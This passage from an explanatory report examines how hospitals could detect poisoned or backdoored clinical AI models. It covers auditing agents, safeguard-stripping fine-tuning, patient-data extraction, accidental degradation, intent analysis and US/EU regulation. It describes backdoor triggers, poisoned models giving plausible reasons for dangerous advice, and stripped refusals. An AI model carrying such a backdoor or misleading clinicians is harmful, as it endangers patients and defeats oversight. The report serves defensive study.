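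The team used attacks from earlier research, including backdoors and a dataset with 1% harmful examples, to create eight compromised models. It also fine-tuned five models on harmless data. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often audits of the compromised models raised an alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of the harmless models.

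| What the agent could use | Compromised models detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and the standard safety test | 35.6% |
| Training data, questions and a safety test adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All of these except the standard safety test, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run programs | 56.2% |

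Questioning the models alone was almost useless, because several attacks produced harmful answers only when a request had a certain form. The agent could often work out that form from the training data and then confirm it by questioning the fine-tuned model. For the dataset with 1% harmful examples, the agent needed the summaries, because the few examples it chose to read would usually all be harmless.

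Giving the agent more tools did not always help. At a threshold that allowed no false alarms, it detected 6.2% of the attacks with all the tools, compared with 45.3% with only the data, the questions and the adapted test. Repeating the audit helped more. The team ran ten audits using only the data and questions, then had another agent review the reports and reach a verdict. This detected 49.4% of the attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

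Some false alarms were partly justified. One harmless dataset taught a model a less widely used language, and the resulting model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Nobody had attacked the model, but the agent was right that fine-tuning had weakened its safeguards, which a hospital would want to know.

The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. A hospital's dataset could be unlike the data used to train any of them. All the attacks aimed to make a model comply with harmful requests, so the results are more relevant to weakened safeguards and backdoors than to falsified treatment advice. To detect poisoned medical answers, an agent would have to recognize that the advice was wrong.

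A hospital would also have to let the agent read its patient notes. It could keep them in-house by running an open-weight model, but the one Egler and colleagues tried, Qwen 2.5 72B, was worse than Claude Sonnet 4 at discovering the attacks. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better.

### Disagreement between models

If several models have different training data, an attack on one of them should make it disagree with the others. Abtahi proposes using a system called MEDLEY to look for such disagreements. It would run models from different suppliers, together with earlier versions of the hospital's own model, on the same cases. Staff would first record how often the models normally disagree, then investigate when disagreement rises for a particular group of patients or type of decision.

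Comparing the latest models from several suppliers could help explain the change. If they agree with one another but differ from older versions, medical practice may have changed. If only one supplier's model differs from the rest, that model deserves attention.

MEDLEY has been proposed as a way to detect poisoning but has not been validated for it. Abtahi describes it as a conceptual framework and lists computing cost, the number of alerts and the false alarm rate as open questions. Running several models on every case could be expensive, and clinicians may start to ignore alerts if there are too many.

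In the constructed hospital, an overall disagreement rate would not be enough to reveal poisoning. Suppose the hospital's model normally disagrees with a comparison model on 4% of cases, and the question about the painkiller arises in 2% of cases. If poisoning makes the model wrong in half of those, disagreement on this question rises from 4% to about 52%. The overall rate rises only from 4% to 5%, which staff might attribute to chance. They would have to check the rate for each clinical question to see the problem.

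Comparing versions of the same model can also miss the attack. If the falsified notes entered the data two years ago, every version since then may give the same false recommendation. Models from different suppliers are less likely to have been trained on those notes, but their answers would also differ from those of the hospital's model for legitimate reasons, because the hospital's model was fine-tuned to follow local practice.

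### How often an alarm is right

The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common compromised models are. Nobody knows the real rate, but suppose for illustration that 1 in 200 checkpoints is contaminated. Suppose also that a test flags every contaminated checkpoint and 2.5% of clean ones, roughly the performance that Parekh reports for the smallest model. Among 2,000 checkpoints, the test would flag all 10 contaminated ones and about 50 of the 1,990 clean ones, so only about one in six alarms would be correct.

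This is the same calculation as for a flagged record in membership inference, with contaminated checkpoints in place of members (π = 0.005, T = 1 and F = 0.025).

A second test can make an alarm much more convincing. Suppose the hospital gives each flagged checkpoint to an auditing agent that catches 56.2% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If the agent also raises an alarm, the probability of contamination rises from 17% to about 92%. But if the hospital acted only when both tests raised an alarm, it would miss nearly half of the contaminated checkpoints that the first test caught. The calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If harmless fine-tuning that weakened the safeguards could set off both, two alarms would be less convincing.

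Tests that screen every answer have the same problem more often, because harmful answers may be rare. If half of the passages in the knowledge-graph experiment were harmful, a sensitivity of 91.9% and a precision of 80% would mean that the method wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless passages. With the same error rates, if only 1% of a hospital's recommendations were harmful, about one flag in 25 would be correct, and clinicians would probably stop reading the flags.

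False alarms would burden a hospital much less if it tested only its quarterly checkpoints. At a false alarm rate of 2.5%, it would see one about every ten years. If 1 in 200 checkpoints were contaminated, it would see a genuine alarm about every fifty years. Any single alarm would more likely be false than true, but alarms would be rare enough for the hospital to investigate each one thoroughly.

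## How can deliberate damage be told from accidental damage?

A detection test can show that a model has changed for the worse, but not whether anyone meant to change it, because the model's weights reflect only what it learned. If a hospital trains a model on 100 false answers, it gets the same weights whether an attacker or a tired clerk entered them, as long as the training settings and the order of the data are the same.

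When the training data is the only route by which someone's intent could have affected the weights,

P(intent | weights, data) = P(intent | data)

An investigator who already has the data learns nothing more about intent from the weights. The weights can help locate the damage, but evidence of intent has to come from the history of the data, such as who wrote each entry, when, and what they knew at the time. If someone may have edited the weights directly, the access logs of the machines that store them can also provide evidence of intent.

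Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, count malicious or heavily biased training data as poisoning whether or not anyone introduced it on purpose. Hossain and colleagues instead use the actor's purpose to separate malicious from accidental tampering. Parekh's comparison of activations responds to harmful content regardless of who added it. Each of the four attacks has an accidental counterpart, called inadvertent degradation, which is a loss of accuracy, safety or privacy that nobody intended.

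### The accidental counterpart of each attack

Outdated guidance can have the same effect as poisoning. Suppose a regulator warns against the painkiller in kidney disease, and 100 of the constructed hospital's 200 notes on that question date from before the warning. The doctors acted properly at the time, but the model learns the old advice with a q of 0.5, just as if an attacker had falsified 100 answers. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes this risk. After a drug safety alert, staff can edit a system of fixed rules by hand, but a model that learns from past records has no examples of the new practice. Dates would help an investigator tell the two causes apart, because outdated answers would come from many doctors and stop soon after the warning, whereas an attacker would have no reason to stop then.

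Accidental labelling errors are usually too inconsistent to teach a model one particular wrong answer. But if all the annotators use the same misprinted dosing table, their errors will be as consistent as an attacker's.

The accidental counterpart of a backdoor is a spurious correlation, a feature that accompanies an answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto training images of cats and left the labels correct. The model then tended to classify other things as cats when a hat was in the picture. They also found a natural trigger in a standard, untampered image collection. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model classify the whole picture as a tennis ball. They conclude that no method can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about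 the data or the attack. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar weaknesses in image models trained on clean data.

A hospital's templates could create a natural trigger. If a heart clinic's standard sentence nearly always precedes a prescription for an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots), the model might recommend the drug whenever that sentence appears, even for a patient with no heart disease.

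An attacker can remove a model's safeguards, but fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode them by accident. The training examples often help to show which happened, because an attacker usually needs examples in which the model complies with harmful requests. However, careless replies from real doctors can have a similar effect.

A model memorizes some of its training text whether or not anyone plans to extract it, so the evidence of intent in a patient data leak is in the queries. A doctor who asks for a summary and receives another patient's name has found a leak by accident. Someone who submits the opening lines of hundreds of notes is probably looking for one, although the hospital's own privacy testers would do the same. If a supplier deliberately prepared the base model to reveal later training data, a leak could still look like ordinary memorization until someone discovered the secret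 instruction.

### Dataset shift

A model's performance can decline even if its weights stay the same. Dataset shift is a difference between the data that trained a model and the data it now meets. If x is a patient's record and y is the correct answer, the probability of meeting the pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor changes when different patients arrive or when staff record the same patients differently. The second changes when the right answer for the same patient changes, for example after a new guideline. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists changes in how common a disease is, new treatment guidelines and new laboratory hardware among the causes.

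The effect can be large and sudden. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* followed a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as COVID-19 reached the hospitals. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

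A data shift can also worsen a model's performance far more for some groups of patients than for others. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicted deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the use of two blood tests fell: BNP, which indicates strain on the heart, and D-dimer, which helps to detect clots. After the change in BNP testing, the model's AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for cancers. But when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive version of another heart test, the researchers detected no shift. An investigator who finds that a laboratory changed a test therefore still has to check whether the change caused the damage.

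These results weaken Abtahi's proposal to recognize poisoning by looking for disagreements between models that are concentrated in certain periods and patient groups, because an ordinary change in testing in Toronto also damaged the model's predictions during a particular period and for particular groups.

Other shifts take years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimated how a sepsis model from 2008–2010 would perform on 100 intensive-care patients in 2017–2019. It would miss one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89 than it would have in 2008–2010. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the AUC of a model that nobody retrained fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. A slow decline like this is easier to tell from the effects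 of poisoned training data, which would appear as soon as the hospital deployed the newly trained version.

A change in record-keeping alone can change a model's behaviour. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tested models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. At one hospital, false alarms for all three conditions increased over the years, probably because staff were recording more observations per patient. Alert rates at the other hospital stayed stable. Someone who looked only at the first hospital might have suspected that the models were at fault.

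### Changed codes

Hospital software identifies drugs, tests and diagnoses by codes, so a small change to a code can disable advice about a single drug. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an alert reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. The alert stopped working after the drug's internal identifier changed in another system. A researcher found the fault by chance while demonstrating the software, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

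*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults caused by software ignoring or mishandling how a patient takes a drug. Several hospitals had an alert that suggested a beta-blocker for certain heart patients. It did not appear for patients who used timolol eye drops for glaucoma, because the list of beta-blockers included the eye drops and so these patients seemed to be taking the drug already.

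Another fault was in one organization's software, which warned about duplicate drugs only if the patient took both by the same route. No warning appeared when a doctor prescribed an injected anticoagulant for a patient already taking one by mouth. The setting makes sense for many drugs, since a patient can safely use a medicated shampoo and a tablet with the same ingredient, but two anticoagulants together can cause serious bleeding. Someone looking for an attack would find a missing warning about one dangerous class of drugs highly suspicious.

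All of these alerts used fixed rules rather than trained models. A recommendation model could still learn the same mistakes if the hospital used the same lists to select the model's training records or wrote the codes into patient notes. In the eye-drop case, for example, the training data would describe heart patients as already taking a beta-blocker when they were not.

### Feedback loops

Retraining is a common remedy for dataset shift. In the children's emergency department study, weekly retraining kept the AUC at 0.838 in 2024. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found average AUCs of 0.893 with half-yearly retraining, 0.892 with quarterly retraining and 0.875 with none.

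But retraining can also cause damage if the model has changed the care that its new training data describes. I.M. Matters (2023), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reports on a simulation that used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, its ability to recognize patients who would survive, after one retraining on data that its own use had influenced. In another scenario, a new mortality model built after the hospital had introduced a model for kidney injury lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

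*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a model's success can make it less accurate after retraining. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis. Doctors respond to its warnings and prevent half of the 40 expected cases. The records now show only 20 cases, so a model retrained on them would estimate the risk for such patients at 20%. If doctors then treat fewer of these patients, the preventable cases return.

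This kind of damage appears just after retraining, as the effects of poisoned records would. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, researchers still need better ways to distinguish dataset shift from changes caused by a model's own use. An investigator who suspects an attack has to distinguish it from both of these.

Retraining on AI-written records can also make a model's output less varied. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 synthetic items, including clinical text, image reports and medical images. When models were trained on earlier models' output without human checks, their own output converged on generic cases, while false confidence hid the loss of reliability. After two generations, physicians who didn't know the documentation was AI-generated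 found it clinically useless. If a recommendation model trained on such records stopped suggesting a rare diagnosis, the omission could look deliberate.

### Possible signs of intent

Some patterns are more common in attacks than in accidents. The strength of such a clue is

P(clue | intent) / P(clue | accident)

A clue with a strength of 1 is equally likely whether the damage was deliberate or accidental, so it does not help distinguish them. Each clue below has an innocent explanation, and the clue grows stronger only as investigators rule that explanation out.

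Accidents can also confine harm to one drug or one group of patients, so narrow harm suggests that somebody chose a target but doesn't prove it. The changed codes in Boston affected a single drug. Abtahi cites a method of estimating kidney function that took the patient's race into account and delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until its removal in 2022.

A model can fail on one person's data without having been sabotaged. Karlsen and Eilertsen fine-tuned two models to sort computer security alerts into malicious and harmless. They added 100 mislabelled alerts to teach the models that anything from a user called Alice was harmless, and the poisoned models then dismissed all the malicious alerts from her account. However, clean versions trained only on correct labels also dismissed 20% of these alerts in the first model and 71% in the second. An investigator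 who saw only the second clean model could easily have suspected sabotage. Comparing the clean and poisoned versions shows that the poisoned data added 80 percentage points to the first model's failure rate and 29 to the second's.

To rule out a coding fault, investigators can check whether the harm appears everywhere the suspect code is used. If five drugs share a faulty list and the model gives bad advice about only one of them, the list is a poor explanation. They should also check whether the harm began around the time that laboratory tests, guidelines or the mix of patients changed.

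Bad advice that benefits someone, such as the maker of a drug that the model starts to favour, is weak evidence of deliberate damage on its own, because almost any change in prescribing benefits some company. The hospital might also have switched drugs openly to save money. The evidence is much stronger if investigators find a payment or a message that connects the beneficiary with someone who could alter the advice.

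Prosecutors found a financial motive behind a clinical alert in software from Practice Fusion, a US supplier of electronic health records. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer to influence doctors' prescribing through its software. It had sought nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain treatment. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, and Practice Fusion advertised the expected return from additional opioid prescriptions. The alert alone could have passed for poor medical judgement, but the payment and the sales pitch showed that it was meant to increase opioid prescriptions.

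An arbitrary trigger, such as a meaningless string of letters that changes the model's recommendation, may have an innocent origin even though it seems deliberate. De-identification software may replace names with odd codes, and an export program may insert error messages. If 50 notes contain the same string and the same wrong answer, chance is an unlikely cause, but a template with a faulty default order could produce that result. Investigators would need to find out which person or program first wrote the string, and whether it appears in patients' original records or only in the training copy. An innocent origin becomes much less likely if no program or template can produce the string and it occurs only beside false answers.

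If one account made most of the false entries, its owner may be an attacker or the only specialist who answers such questions. Several people may also share the login, or a program may use it to write thousands of entries. An account that wrote 90% of all answers about a drug should also have written about 90% of the wrong ones if it makes mistakes as often as everyone else. Investigators can therefore compare the account's error rate with other people's on the same question, rather than just count its false entries. Login times, locations and devices can help show who was using the account.

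Edits made just before a retraining suggest that somebody wanted them in the new model before anyone could review them. If edits were spread evenly over a 90-day quarter, only about 4% would fall in the last four days. But people often finish work just before a deadline, and a new guideline may take effect at the start of a quarter. Investigators can compare the edits with how the same person and their colleagues worked before earlier deadlines. The timing would be stronger evidence if the hospital had moved the retraining date at short notice and the edits had moved with it, as long as the person knew about the change and had no ordinary reason to hurry.

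If investigators retrain the model without the suspect records and its advice returns to normal, those records probably caused the fault. Retraining can change a model's behaviour by chance, and removing any large group of records might also help, so investigators need to repeat the test and compare the results with those from removing other records. The test can't show intent, because removing false records restores the model whether their author lied or misread a table. Recovery is equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

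### A change in anticoagulant advice

Suppose the example hospital's model recommends doses of an anticoagulant, which must be reduced for patients with poor kidney function to avoid bleeding. In testing, the model wrongly recommended the full dose for 5% of these patients before a quarterly retraining and for 40% afterwards.

The investigators first run the previous checkpoint on the latest notes. It still makes the error in about 5% of cases, so a change in the notes is unlikely to be the cause. The new checkpoint makes the error in 40% of older notes too, so the fault arose in the retraining. The investigators find no new guideline and no change to the drug's codes.

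They then examine the 200 training examples on this question. Eighty recommend the full dose, which matches the model's 40% error rate. Of these 80, 70 are corrections entered from one pharmacist's account during the four days before the hospital extracted its training data. Removing those 70 would leave 10 wrong examples among 130, and the simple formula for q predicts an error rate of about 8%. As a control, the investigators separately remove 70 examples chosen at random from the original 200. That would leave about 52 wrong examples among 130, so the error rate should stay near 40%. If repeated retraining confirms both predictions, the investigators have strong evidence that the 70 entries from that account caused the change.

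They still don't know whether the pharmacist, or someone else using the account, meant to cause it. For illustration, suppose that one in every 100 faults of this kind is deliberate, which gives prior odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that the concentration in one account has a strength of 10 and the timing has a strength of 5. If the two clues are independent, both in attacks and in accidents, then

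odds of intent = (1/99) × 10 × 5 = 50/99

probability of intent = 50 / (50 + 99) ≈ 34%

An accident is still about twice as likely as an attack. The successful removal test doesn't change this, because it would multiply the odds by 1. The result depends heavily on the prior, however. With the same clues, the probability of an attack would be about 5% if one fault in 1,000 were deliberate, and about 85% if one in ten were.

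The two clues may well be connected. A pharmacist who is responsible for all the anticoagulant corrections and clears a backlog before each deadline would innocently produce both. The second strength should therefore come from cases in which the first clue is already present:

P(timing | account, intent) / P(timing | account, accident)

Suppose last-minute edits occur in 60% of single-account attacks and 40% of single-account accidents. Once the investigators know that a single account was involved, the timing clue has a strength of only 1.5. The table shows how the result changes with that strength when the prior odds and the first clue stay the same.

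| Strength of the timing clue, given the account | Probability of intent |
|---|---|
| 1 (timing adds nothing) | 9% |
| 1.5 | 13% |
| 5 (the clues are independent) | 34% |
| 20 | 67% |

Dependence can also make the second clue stronger, as in the last row. For example, if staff normally had to enter corrections on the day of the visit, an honest specialist would almost never make 70 of them at the end of the quarter.

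The advice the pharmacist gave about their own patients during those weeks could be more informative than either clue. If they honestly believed that the full dose was right, the same mistake should appear there. Suppose they consistently recommended the reduced dose for real patients but the full dose in the training corrections, and that this contradiction is ten times as likely in an attack as in an accident. The probability of intent would then rise from 34% to about 83%. If their advice to real patients contained the same mistake, and this were ten times as likely in an accident, the probability would instead fall from 34% to about 5%. The contradiction would strengthen the case that someone acted deliberately, but it would not prove that the pharmacist did, because someone else could have used a stolen password.

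### Confirmed incidents and projected ones

A realistic prior would require a record of real attacks, which Abtahi's analysis doesn't provide. Its eight attack scenarios, including the biased feedback and staged patient visits described earlier, are projections, not documented incidents. Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), an interview with Abtahi, states that the analysis doesn't claim health care is under attack.

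The analysis draws on 41 research studies and doesn't survey hospitals' incident reports, so the absence of a confirmed attack in it is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A hospital might have missed an attack or recorded its effects as dataset shift. Accidental faults, by comparison, are well documented. This difference supports a low initial estimate of the share of faults that are deliberate, but it can't establish whether that share is one in 100 or one in 10,000.

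Abtahi's detection delays are also projections, based on expert judgement informed by laboratory studies. Nobody measured the time between a real attack and its discovery. The shortest estimate is three to six months, for a manipulated operating-room schedule, and the longest is three to five years, for biased transplant allocation. The estimate for biased feedback to a clinical language model is six to 12 months. Abtahi rates confidence as medium for five of the scenarios and low for the other three. The estimates of harm to patients partly assume that hospitals detect an attack within 12 to 24 months, so they aren't independent evidence that detection takes that long.

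The Practice Fusion case confirms that people have deliberately corrupted clinical advice for money. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped to design. The settlement also covered thirteen other arrangements with drug companies, which remain allegations. But the Department of Justice doesn't describe the alerts as the output of a trained model, and the company that ran the software was itself responsible, so nobody had to poison any data. The case is therefore little evidence of how often anyone attacks a model through its training data.

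### What should not wait for a finding of intent

The patients in the anticoagulant example face the same risk of bleeding whatever the pharmacist intended. If the hospital sees ten such patients a day, the model will recommend the wrong dose for about four of them each day it stays in use. The hospital should stop the model from giving this advice, tell clinicians about the fault and review patients who may already have received the wrong dose. Returning to the previous checkpoint would help here because the fault arose in the retraining, but it wouldn't help if the cause were a changed drug code in the incoming notes.

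The hospital also needs to save the faulty checkpoint, the exact training data, the original records and the logs as evidence before repairing anything. If an engineer deletes the 70 entries and retrains immediately, the model may recover, but the hospital could lose its best chance of finding out who wrote them and why.

Investigators should also look for other damage before they know the cause. A mistaken pharmacist has probably made errors only on subjects they handle, but an attacker may have altered other answers or planted a backdoor, so investigators should check for both until they can rule out an attack. Meanwhile, the hospital can stop the account from adding training data without accusing its owner, since an honest misunderstanding or a stolen password would also lead to more false entries.

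A suspected leak of patient data is equally urgent. Cutting off access to the model protects patients whether or not the person who found the leak was looking for it.

Disciplinary action and criminal accusations depend on intent. A 34% probability, based partly on an invented prior, would justify interviewing the pharmacist and examining the login records, but not treating the pharmacist as guilty.

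## What can a hospital do at each stage, and what do the rules require?

The investigation into the pharmacist's account would have failed if the hospital hadn't recorded who entered each correction and kept the previous checkpoint. A hospital has to set up such controls before anything goes wrong. Some also prevent attacks or limit the harm, but each covers only part of the pipeline.

### Before training

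A hospital that downloads a base model can check that it received the file the supplier released. Software computes a hash, a short string derived from the whole file, and compares it with the hash the supplier published. Changing a single weight changes the hash. A digital signature also proves that the hash came from someone who holds the supplier's secret key, so an intruder at a download site can't replace both the file and its hash undetected.

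The *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US healthcare organizations, calls for both checks before deployment. The checks detect an edited copy of a popular model, as long as the hospital gets the key from the real supplier, but they don't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier signed it.

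For higher-risk systems, the guide also recommends asking the supplier for a list of the model's components, including its base model, the sources of its fine-tuning data and its software libraries. If researchers later find that a component was compromised, the hospital can quickly check whether its model uses it. Developers of open-source models usually offer no warranty or support, so a hospital that uses one bears the risk itself.

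For its own data, the hospital needs a record of where each example came from, who wrote the answer, and which people or programs changed it. Someone with administrator rights could rewrite that history, so the software can link the entries:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function. Changing entry 40 changes h₄₀ and every hash after it. If someone outside the data team keeps a copy of the latest hash, the hospital can detect the change. The history helps against poisoning and backdoors because it exposes changes made between the patient's record and the training copy. It doesn't expose a false answer that someone entered openly, but it shows who entered it.

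Independent review can catch that answer. A second clinician answers the same note without seeing the first answer, and a third settles any disagreement. The review can also remove careless advice that would weaken the model's safeguards. It fails if both clinicians rely on the same outdated dosing table. It is also expensive, so a hospital might reserve it for drugs and tests where a mistake is dangerous.

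Limiting each person's contribution costs less. Suppose the hypothetical hospital accepts no more than 20 of its 200 painkiller answers from any one person. An insider who would have falsified 100 can now falsify only 20, and other clinicians write the remaining 80. In the simple formula, q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and no patient gets the false recommendation if the software always chooses the most probable answer. The hospital needs enough specialists to write the other answers. It also needs to limit each person's share of the whole dataset, because a backdoor may need only a few dozen examples in total.

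Separation of duties means that no one person can do all three jobs of extracting the data, training the model and releasing it. This makes it harder for an engineer to remove safeguards by swapping the dataset or the LoRA file, and it reduces the number of people who can copy a model that has memorized patient records. It doesn't stop two people from doing these things together. At a small hospital, one engineer may do all three jobs, and requiring a manager's approval adds little if the manager can't interpret the training logs.

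### Before and after release

Test cases drawn from the hospital's own records may contain the same falsified answers as the training data. A hospital can avoid this with a trusted test set, written by clinicians who don't supply training answers and stored where the training team can't read or change it.

The choice of test cases matters more than their number. In a random set of 300 notes, only about six would involve the painkiller, so errors on half of them would barely change the overall score. A set chosen to include 20 such cases would show about ten errors, all involving the same drug. The set can also include requests the model should refuse, to check its safeguards, and attempts to extract training text, to check for leakage. The set would still miss a backdoor if none of its cases contained the trigger.

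In a staged release, the new checkpoint first runs on current patients without showing its recommendations to clinicians, and staff compare its answers with those of the version in use. If the hospital's model handles 100 patients a day, about two a day raise the painkiller question, so a two-week trial would cover about 28 such patients and produce about 14 false recommendations. This works only if staff compare the versions question by question and the older version is sound.

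A fixed rule outside the model can block some harm, whatever caused it. Abtahi recommends designs that use explicit medical rules to flag a model's output, for example when it suggests drugs that are dangerous together. A rule against the painkiller in kidney disease would protect the hospital's patients even if half the training answers were false. But rules cover only known dangers, and a changed drug code can disable a rule without warning.

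Once the model is in use, the hospital should log which checkpoint produced each recommendation, so that it can find the affected patients if the model proves faulty. It can also use the logs to detect attempts to extract patient data, unless the attacker runs a stolen copy of the model.

Security and privacy conflict over how long a hospital should keep its logs. University Hospital Bonn's 30-day limit on stored chats reduces what a thief could steal. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises keeping logs of AI output that informed a clinical decision for as long as the medical record. If a poisoned model went unnoticed for six to 12 months, as Abtahi projects for biased feedback, Bonn would have deleted most of the evidence under its limit. A hospital could partly resolve this conflict by keeping the model's checkpoint number and the recommendation in the patient's record and deleting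 the rest of the chat.

The same delay affects which checkpoints to keep. If the hospital releases a new version every quarter and a fault takes a year to discover, the last clean version may be four or five releases old. That version will also lack the past year's new guidelines, so the hospital should run the trusted test set on old checkpoints before it needs to go back to one, and practise working without the model in case none is safe. Going back to an old checkpoint can't recover patient data that has already leaked. If the false records stay in the dataset, the next retraining will bring the fault back.

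### An insider and a supplier

The table shows how these controls apply to two attacks on the hypothetical hospital. In one, an insider falsifies 100 answers about the painkiller. In the other, someone compromises the supplier and plants a backdoor in the base model before the supplier signs it.

| Control | Insider with 100 false answers | Compromised supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | No effect | Passes the model, because the signature is genuine |
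| History of each example | Identifies the account, but doesn't block the answers | No effect |
| Second clinician's answers | Stops the attack if the review covers this question | No effect |
| Limit of 20 answers per person | Prevents the false answer from becoming the most common | No effect |
| Separation of duties | Little effect, because writing answers is the insider's job | No effect |
| Trusted test set | Blocks release if it covers this question | Misses the backdoor unless a case contains the trigger |
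| Staged release | Shows the change if staff compare by question | Misses the backdoor until a patient's note sets it off |
| Fixed medical rule | Blocks the false recommendation | Blocks it only if the planted advice breaks a rule |
| Earlier checkpoint | Removes the fault once someone finds it | No help if it uses the same base model |

The hospital has several good chances to stop the insider, and the cheapest is the limit on contributions. None of these controls reliably stops the supplier. The best remaining protection is to compare the model's answers with those of another supplier's model and to keep a second base model ready as a replacement.

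According to Abtahi, a hospital that builds its own model still faces these problems, because insiders can reach the training data either way and a hospital usually has a smaller security team than a large vendor.

### US rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Federal law excludes some software that advises clinicians from this category. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A model that only reads notes can meet the first condition. The second is harder for a language model to meet, because the reasons it writes may not be what produced the recommendation. For example, the models that Yang and colleagues poisoned gave plausible reasons for dangerous advice.

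If the model is a medical device, its maker usually needs the FDA's authorization to market it. For devices that can connect to the internet, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires applicants to plan for newly found vulnerabilities and provide reasonable assurance of security. The law doesn't mention poisoning. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists it among the threats that makers should address, but FDA guidance isn't binding, so tests against poisoning are advised rather than specifically required. Abtahi argues that the FDA focuses more on gradual loss of performance than on attacks, and wants tests against poisoning to be compulsory before authorization.

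It is less clear how this applies to a hospital that builds a device only for its own patients. The FDA's registration exemption covers licensed practitioners who make devices for their own practice, but it doesn't mention hospitals. If the FDA has authorized the model, each quarterly retraining may need a new application unless it falls within a plan for certain changes that the agency approved in advance.

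The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers nearly all US hospitals, whether or not their model is a medical device. Its Security Rule applies to identifiable patient information that a hospital handles electronically, which includes the notes the model reads in use but not properly de-identified training notes. The rule requires hospitals to analyse risks, protect records from improper alteration, log and review activity in their systems, and evaluate their security periodically. It doesn't prescribe any test for poisoning or for whether training data can be extracted from the model.

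### European rules

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Providers must guard, where appropriate, against attacks including the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems, but neither article specifies which attacks to simulate. Abtahi is therefore right that the Act doesn't specifically require adversarial testing of medical AI. It explicitly requires such testing only for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the small open models that most hospitals fine-tune are unlikely to be among them.

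Article 15 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A model that recommends drugs or tests would usually have the later date, because EU law generally treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

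Article 15 of the AI Act may not apply to a hospital's own model. EU device law lets a hospital make a device for its own use without an outside assessment, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs and the hospital doesn't transfer the device to another organization. The AI Act classifies a medical device as high-risk only when it needs that assessment, so such a model would appear to fall outside the high-risk category. It would still have to meet device law's general safety requirements, which include information security. A model for emergency triage could still be high-risk because the Act lists that use separately.

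Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only after a significant change in design. The regulation doesn't settle whether quarterly retraining counts as one. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant change.

The requirements may also shrink before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law offers equal protection. Parts of the AI Act, including Article 15, can then be limited for those products. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the medical-device rules and change the AI Act's list of product laws.

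The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies whenever a hospital in the EU fine-tunes a model on notes about identifiable patients. It still applies if the hospital replaces names with codes but someone could work out who the patients are. Article 32 requires the hospital to have security suited to the risk and to test it regularly. The hospital decides whether those tests include attempts to poison the model or extract patient records from it.

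### Sector guidance

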